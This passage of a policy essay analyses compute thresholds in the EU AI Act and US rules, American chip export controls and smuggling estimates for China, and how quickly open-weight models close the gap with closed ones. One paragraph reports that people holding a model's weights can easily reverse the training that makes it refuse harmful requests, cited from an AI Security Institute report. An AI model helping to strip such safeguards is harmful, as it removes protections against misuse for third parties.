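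Developers can also stay under a compute threshold by reusing existing models. They can train a finished model further, enlarge it, or train a smaller model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that enlarging an existing model cuts training compute by 20% to 76%, and that distillation and related methods cut it by up to about tenfold. They found that neither the EU Act nor the American order specified how to count the compute behind a distilled model.

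They propose lowering the threshold for reused models in proportion to the compute the method saves, which would put the EU threshold for a distilled model at 10^24 FLOP. For further training, they suggest that the American rules should count the extra compute once it exceeds 15% of the original amount. This figure is based on a statistical relationship in which about 14.4% more compute reduces a model's error rate by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that a test can reliably detect. The lower thresholds looked manageable when they wrote, because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP, compared with fewer than 20 above 10^25. Both groups will keep growing as hardware gets cheaper.

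### Hooker's objection and the replies

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is the best-known case against thresholds. Published in July 2024, when the American order was in force and the EU was about to bring in its Act, it called thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that lawmakers were overestimating anyone's ability to predict which skills would emerge at which scale. Hooker also argued that many techniques greatly improved a model's performance without adding to its training compute.

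Two events that September made the objection more pressing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill with a 10^26 threshold, and asked whether regulators should judge a system by its actual risks instead of the cost and number of computations needed to develop it. OpenAI also released o1, a model that gained much of its ability from reasoning at length when it ran.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they want to use it to decide which models to examine. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written soon after the veto, proposed that regulators first require tests for dangerous capabilities on every model above a certain size, then impose restrictions based only on the results. Without the size cutoff, every start-up would have to pay for tests on models that almost certainly pose no such danger.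 Other filters, such as the number of users, are less closely related to capability, and many are available only after release.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise describe compute as "one tool among many" and see capability tests as a supplement to it. Pistillo, who catalogued the loopholes, also worked on *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which defends thresholds as a trigger for further scrutiny and insists on a way to update them.

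The defenders are right that a filter is needed. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, too many to test each one for whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Compute is easy to estimate, and a developer knows it before training begins. Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to a law that uses compute as its only test, or one that never updates the threshold.

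The EU has been slow to change its threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission can do so without reopening the whole Act. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on an update. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to one, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. The Act's text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, a figure that dates from 2023. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models six days later.

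### Other ways into the rules, and how much warning a threshold gives

The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can consider benchmark results and the number of people the model reaches. This power could cover an efficient model, a distilled one, or one that becomes dangerous when it runs for longer.

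But somebody first has to notice the model. The presumption puts the burden on the developer only above the compute threshold. Below it, officials have to find evidence of dangerous capability among far more models, and they can see little of a system that a company keeps for internal use. The AI Office can request information, but this is most useful when it already knows whom to ask. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

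A threshold therefore gives regulators a fairly dependable early list of the developers with the largest declared training runs. If new dangers tend to appear first in those runs, they are a good place to start testing. The threshold cannot show that a model on the list is dangerous or that one off the list is safe, and it doesn't slow anyone down.

The list also gives some warning of what smaller developers will be able to do later. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU line. Other developers could reach the same capability below the line after about three years if efficiency improves 2.1 times a year, two years if it improves threefold, and one year if it improves tenfold. California's line is itself 10^26, so they could get below it almost immediately. Heavy use of compute at run time could shorten the interval everywhere, so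 any safeguards that the first tests show are needed would have to be ready quickly.

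## Have limits on chip access held against a determined government?

American export controls on AI chips restrict the hardware itself, whereas compute thresholds leave developers free to train whatever their hardware allows. The controls have mainly targeted China since October 2022. They are the largest real-world test of whether limits on compute can hold against a government determined to evade them. China has money, its own chip industry and little reason to help enforce the controls. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

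So far, the controls have left China with much less compute than the United States, but far more than a developer needs to train a powerful model.

### Four years of rules and responses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. In October 2022 it stopped sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. The limit was based on a chip's arithmetic speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data slowly enough to be legal to sell. Its customers lost little from the change, and BIS took a year to close the gap.

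The rules of October 2023 set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but very fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on China and technology, gives these figures for lawful sales of Nvidia chips:

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
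|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Chip counts alone can be very misleading. China bought about 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s provided less than twice as much computing power. Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents is also flawed, because running a finished model depends heavily on memory speed. An H20 may be better than an H100 for that work, although it counts as only 0.15 of one.

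American policy then changed direction several times. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, in January 2025, and that the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, which halted sales. It lifted that restriction in July, but China's government then restricted H20 imports.

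On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, with a 25% fee going to the US government. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20 and nine times the maximum under the normal control thresholds. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default.

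*Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that governments used to change export controls in response to new threats or new technology, not as leverage in negotiations. A limit that can be traded away in negotiations may be lifted for reasons unrelated to the danger it was meant to address. In this case, a chip that BIS had kept out of China for two years became available by licence, even though the underlying concern about Chinese AI had, if anything, grown.

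### The rule on rented computing power

For most of this period, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet, even if it could not lawfully import them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advised that this service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over such services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but BIS restricted remote access in November without the Act.

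The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). Anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that a data centre provides this access needs a licence to send it advanced chips, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

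Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. A total of 12 million TPP is therefore about 760 H100s, which press reports usually round to 750.

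That is a low limit for a company that trains leading models. If 750 H100s each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, they would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had over 2,000 times as much compute as those 750 chips.

The limit covers linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing one pool of chips among several buildings. It also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Suppliers must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether any of them have Chinese owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

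However, BIS can still grant licences under the rule and will decide case by case. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that file reports. BIS considers these countries to have an unusually high risk of diversion, in which controlled chips reach buyers who are not allowed to have them.

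Its legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also now maintains that an older rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements contestable. If a court shared these doubts, the largest lawful gap in the controls could reopen.

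### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI made two estimates of the compute that smugglers brought into China up to the end of 2025, using evidence of chips leaving lawful supply chains and of chips reaching buyers in China.

The diversion estimate starts from a database of alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and news investigations. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them account for nearly 90% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. The missing chips would come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the allegations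 in the database remain unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore discounts the cases, then scales them up to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, most of them selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for the months of the 2025 H20 ban because the Financial Times had reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. It also added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers.

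Epoch AI ran each calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random. The diversion calculation gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the resale calculation gave about 700,000. An average of the two, with more weight on diversion, had a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the resale figure despite the weighting because both distributions have a long tail of high values, and averaging them raises the median.

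Smuggled chips would make up about a third of the compute located in China and 3% of the world's at the median estimate, and more than half of China's at the top of the interval.

The assumed detection rate explains much of this range. Suppose the known cases, after discounts, come to 130,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators and journalists have found 25% of all smuggling, the total is 520,000. If they have found 10%, it is 1.3 million, and if 80%, about 160,000. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a 90% interval from 10% to 80%, although a note to the same report puts the upper end at 60%.

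Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling authorities detect. Epoch AI drew on research into other offences, which suggests that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling because a chip smuggler who is caught once often leaves records of earlier deals. The analogy is reasonable, but a few large undiscovered operations could make the estimate badly wrong.

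Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years, with 90% interval |
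|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI converted them to 103,000 H100-equivalents because about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were slower A100s. With that conversion, ChinaTalk's total would drop to about 415,000. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell models.

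The intervals overlap a great deal, but the overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS, so an error in CNAS's work would affect all three. The estimates can also change because of a single case. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case.

The low end of Epoch AI's interval, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is enough to train 14 models the size of GPT-4 at the same time, if each uses 20,000 chips for a month. Some of the chips are scattered among small buyers, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled ones. But a determined government would need to gather only a small part of them in one place to train one such model.

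### More compute came through lawful routes

China may get around the controls more by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.0 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. The range is wide, from 600,000 to 1.8 million, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million, about 14% of the world's total, once it includes smuggled chips, about 460,000 from lawful imports and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. A colleague estimated what Chinese developers would need to train and run their models and reached nearly the same number.

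ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. This seems inconsistent with the practice of Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot trains on rented chips and prefers foreign providers, according to a person familiar with its operations quoted by Reuters in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Training needs fast connections between the chips, but engineers can control them from another continent.

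The US government also licensed direct sales of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The licenses covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as having alleged military backing.

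Comparing these approvals with the smuggling estimates requires converting the chips to H100-equivalents. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s or 750 H200s, so an H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent. If the AMD chips count as about the same, the approvals come to roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling, and would have increased the compute located in China by nearly half.

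Hardly any of it seems to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that by May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any, and that in July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists large orders still officially marked "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. So these licences did little to weaken the controls in practice, but they show how easily an administration can set a limit aside without anyone breaking the law.

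### Eleven officers abroad

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, David Peters, who heads export enforcement, confirmed that chips were being smuggled and called stopping diversion his office's priority. Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had only 11 officers doing end-use checks overseas, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. An end-use check is a visit to find out whether goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as the buyer said. Those 11 officers cover the whole world and every kind of good BIS controls, from machine tools to chips.

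BIS had about $191 million in funding in the 2025 fiscal year and collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Peters told lawmakers that more money would pay for more agents, analysts and overseas officers. The November rule addresses the shortage partly by requiring chip suppliers to check on data centres, and data centres to check on their customers. This means many more people do the checking, but they are checking on businesses that pay them.

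Peters also called for larger penalties, starting at four times the value of an unlawful deal. Their deterrent effect depends on how often authorities catch smugglers. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a margin of 50% to 100% before other costs. If authorities fined a quarter of deals, a fine of four times the manufacturer's price would cost smugglers, on average, the full price of the goods, cancelling even the larger margin. If they fined a tenth, the average cost would be 40% of the price, less than the smaller margin. Prison sentences add to the deterrent, but only for people whom American courts can reach.

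More officers would therefore do more good than fines alone. They would also check more deliveries, which would give the government a better estimate of how many go missing through smuggling. Without chips that can report their own location, officials now mostly learn about a diversion long after the chips have moved.

### The controls still have an effect

China's own chips have not made up for the limits on foreign ones. McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations who argues for keeping the controls, compared the production plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. He generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's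 chips are improving faster. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and under the two companies' plans it would be 17 times as powerful in the second half of 2027.

China's own chip production is limited mostly by a second set of controls, under which American and allied governments restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. As a result, its leading chipmaker, SMIC, is stuck with a process that Nvidia last used for the A100. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States put under export control in December 2024, limit production further.

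Some of Huawei's chips may themselves be products of evasion. According to McGuire, TSMC unlawfully made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. He thinks most of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips may contain these dies. These two models account for more than three-quarters of the compute that ChinaTalk counts as domestic, so that total could greatly overstate China's manufacturing capacity.

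Huawei's statements in September 2026 fit McGuire's forecast. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said the company could not meet demand even within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

Chinese models also trail American ones, though by less than the gap in hardware would suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best Chinese model scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and the best American model scores 65. It also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put one leading Chinese model six to seven months behind an American one, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months.

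These rankings change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in early October, Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model trailing by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year, and questioned whether the chip controls were useful at all. But that was one benchmark, on which the top scores were 83.4 and 81.1, and only three of its top 15 models were Chinese. American companies have also released several stronger models since.

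China can be only half a year behind with about a seventh of the world's compute because better algorithms let developers reproduce last year's capabilities with less compute, and because some Chinese developers have also trained on the outputs of American models. The size of the lag is therefore weak evidence of how much the chip controls have contributed to it.

McGuire attributes the American lead entirely to compute, arguing that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, disputes part of this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writing that Chinese AI companies have far fewer staff, pay about an eighth as much and have less of the specialised data that developers use after pre-training. If Qian is right, Chinese models would probably trail by some months even without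 export controls. But Qian also regards the shortage of advanced chips and memory as the main constraint on China's computing power, and thinks it makes Chinese companies less attractive to researchers by limiting their freedom to experiment.

The best evidence that the chips matter is the delay that companies expect if they lose them. Moonshot usually has a major release every six months. According to Reuters' sources, it expects to take 12 months or more between releases if it loses its foreign compute entirely, because the capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. One source expected its next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and a source said the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

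These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's depends on a complete cut-off that has not happened. The company has been looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. American companies have also contributed to Z.ai's delay by making it harder to train on their models' outputs. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the limits on training on outputs to affect smaller updates first, and the loss of rented compute to matter more for the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

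Even so, delaying one of China's best developers by about six months would be a substantial result for a single rule. It would also suggest that the earlier controls were much weaker than they looked, because they left this supply open for four years.

### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

The main argument against the controls is that they strengthen the competitor they are supposed to hold back. A Chinese company that cannot count on Nvidia has a reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei can use the money and experience to make better chips. According to McGuire, concern about Huawei's progress was one reason for the decision to allow H200 sales.

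In September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next major chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's current 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026). Developers that have adapted their software to Huawei's chips will find it easier to buy more of them. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but China to become less vulnerable to outside restrictions over time.

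But these orders are small in computing power. A 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, about a fifteenth of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. DeepSeek also intends to use them to run models, and leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training.

The argument also rests on demand being Huawei's main problem, but Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. Banning Nvidia's chips adds to that demand without giving SMIC better machines. As long as the equipment controls hold, extra orders will mostly make customers wait longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that Chinese chips will supply 90% of the home market. That is compatible with a shortage, because the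 market could be much smaller than it would be with Nvidia in it.

The critics have a stronger case over the longer term. Higher revenue and guaranteed customers could help fund China's effort to make its own chip manufacturing equipment, and if that effort succeeds, the chip controls will lose most of their effect. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the leading Western level. Chan would similarly look at how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform.

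### Denying a rival compute does not make anyone careful

The stated purpose of the controls is national security, not the safety of AI systems. BIS described its 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's access to chips critical for military advantage. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The November rule does not make a licence depend on how a Chinese developer tests its models, and the controls do not limit what an American company trains.

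The controls could still reduce the danger indirectly. A compute shortage would delay a Chinese developer that would otherwise have built an unsafe system. A larger lead might also allow American companies to slow down without losing it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible for this reason.

Qian asked people in Washington who made the same argument how large the lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks people's anxiety about China keeps changing how large a lead they want, so "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to regulate. The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. At the end of November, with the new rule in force and Chinese models several months behind, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is consistent with the idea that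 a lead makes restraint easier, but it was one company's decision, and Amodei did not say the rule had caused it. Neither Congress nor the administration has offered to limit American training once the lead reaches a certain size.

A shortage of chips could also make a Chinese developer less careful. Safety research and testing need compute too, and a company that is behind and short of chips may cut them before it cuts the training run.

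The November rule could increase or reduce what American officials know about Chinese companies' use of rented chips. To comply, data centres will have to learn which of their customers have Chinese owners, and operators above the limit will have to apply to BIS, which had no such list before. That should replace some of ChinaTalk's guesswork with records. But the rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to stop renting. A developer that moves its training from a rented cluster in Malaysia to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia may work more slowly for a year or two, but after that American officials will have no customer records to consult or rented chips to cut off.

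## Can these tools reach small private actors?

Hobbyists, start-ups and criminal groups fall outside most of the rules described so far, and lawmakers mostly intended this. A compute threshold exempts everyone who cannot pay for a very large training run, which spares small developers the cost of testing and lets regulators concentrate on a few companies.

The exemption is sound as long as dangerous capabilities need enormous training runs and small actors can use only models they train themselves. Large runs still tend to produce new capabilities first, but small actors can now download powerful models that somebody else paid to train.

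### Leaders arrive first and others follow

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained how a capability spreads. They wrote a model's performance, p, as a function of the money its developer spends on training compute, i:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Either improvement also gives every developer more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

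GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years, the cost of training an equally good model will fall by a factor of 3^5 × 2^2 = 972 in five years, to about $100,000, which a small company could afford. But a developer that still spent $100 million would get the equivalent of nearly 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute. It would probably have found new capabilities long before the small company could match GPT-4.

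Costs have fallen about this fast in at least one field. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The largest developers also keep raising their spending and keeping their best algorithms secret, which widens their lead. The lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which extra compute improved them little and everyone else could catch up. A dangerous capability could have a ceiling too. If a mediocre model can already do the damage, the leaders' advantage is little reassurance.

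Some worrying models never needed a large training run. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, 100,000 times less than the EU threshold. Pilz and colleagues warned that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon. For general-purpose models, though, they expected the largest developers to encounter most dangers first, and concluded that overseeing those developers would help with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

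### Downloading, distilling and retraining

That argument rests on the assumption that actors train their own models. Pilz and colleagues then relaxed this assumption because a developer can publish a model's parameters. Anyone can then run or alter the open-weight model and benefit from the developer's investment.

Some of the strongest open-weight models have also been trained with too little compute to reach the thresholds, so a threshold can miss both a small actor and the model it downloads. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, all released between December 2025 and January 2026, each took an estimated 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half the EU threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released half a year earlier, scored 147 after an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch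 AI labels the Grok 4 compute estimate speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 needed far less compute.

Distillation transfers capability from large models to small ones. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% in 2024 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a Qwen model of the same size, trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, that scored 62%. By May, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 61%, about twice GPT-4's score in mid-2023.

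Users can also train a finished model further, usually with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Most do this for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model a profession's vocabulary, but it can also remove a model's safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, notes that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

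### How long is the lag?

Since small actors depend on what others publish, the useful number is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score, not just one that is statistically hard to distinguish from the closed model's.

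AISI tested only cyberattack skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated computer networks. One simulation required a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In the 32-step simulation, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them and they included no defenders.

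Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, adds two newer measurements. The table puts them beside the others.

| Measurement | Published | Skill tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | About 7 months |
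| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't clearly continue that trend, but it comes from different tests, so the two sets of results can't be treated as a single series.

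The true lag may be somewhat longer than most of these figures. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares scores on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Companies also keep some of their best closed models to themselves, so outside indexes can't count them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

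Four to ten months therefore seems a fair working range for the lag, but it is only an average of past behaviour. If a leading company published its best model, or someone stole and published it, the lag for that model would be zero.

### What can someone run at home?

An open-weight model may be too big to run on the computer of the person who downloads it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Even compressed to about half a byte per parameter, it would need around 1.5 terabytes of memory. A top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill about 47 of them. A company or a well-funded criminal group could obtain that much hardware, but most hobbyists could not.

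Small private actors can wait for a smaller model to match today's frontier performance. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 to catch up with the frontier. It calculated that an RTX 5090 could hold a compressed model of about 40 billion parameters, drew a trend line through the best scores of models below that size, and compared it with the trend for the best models of any size. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

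The longer figure may be closer to what users experience in ordinary use, because developers of small models tend to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is also more than a year old, and it assumed fairly short texts. Models that reason at length need more memory, so a given card can hold fewer parameters.

Running costs have also fallen. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In AISI's tests, the open models were cheaper than the older closed models they matched. At advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on cyber tasks that both models always solved. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

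### Turning a lag into a deadline

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and Pilz and colleagues call it the "critical period". Defenders can use only part of it, because people first have to notice the danger and agree on what to do.

Suppose a closed model with a dangerous new capability comes out on 1 January, and open-weight models lag by six months. Almost anyone can then get a model with that capability and no safeguards by 1 July. If testers take one month to recognise the danger, and governments and companies take two more to decide on a response, three months remain to carry it out.

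| Lag | Months left to carry out a response |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 |
| 6 months | 3 |
| 8 months | 5 |
| 10 months | 7 |

If the lag falls from eight months to four, the usable time falls from five months to one, because noticing and deciding still take three months. Early warning helps a lot for the same reason. If the developer finds the capability two months before release and tells the people who will have to respond, the usable time at a six-month lag rises from three months to five.

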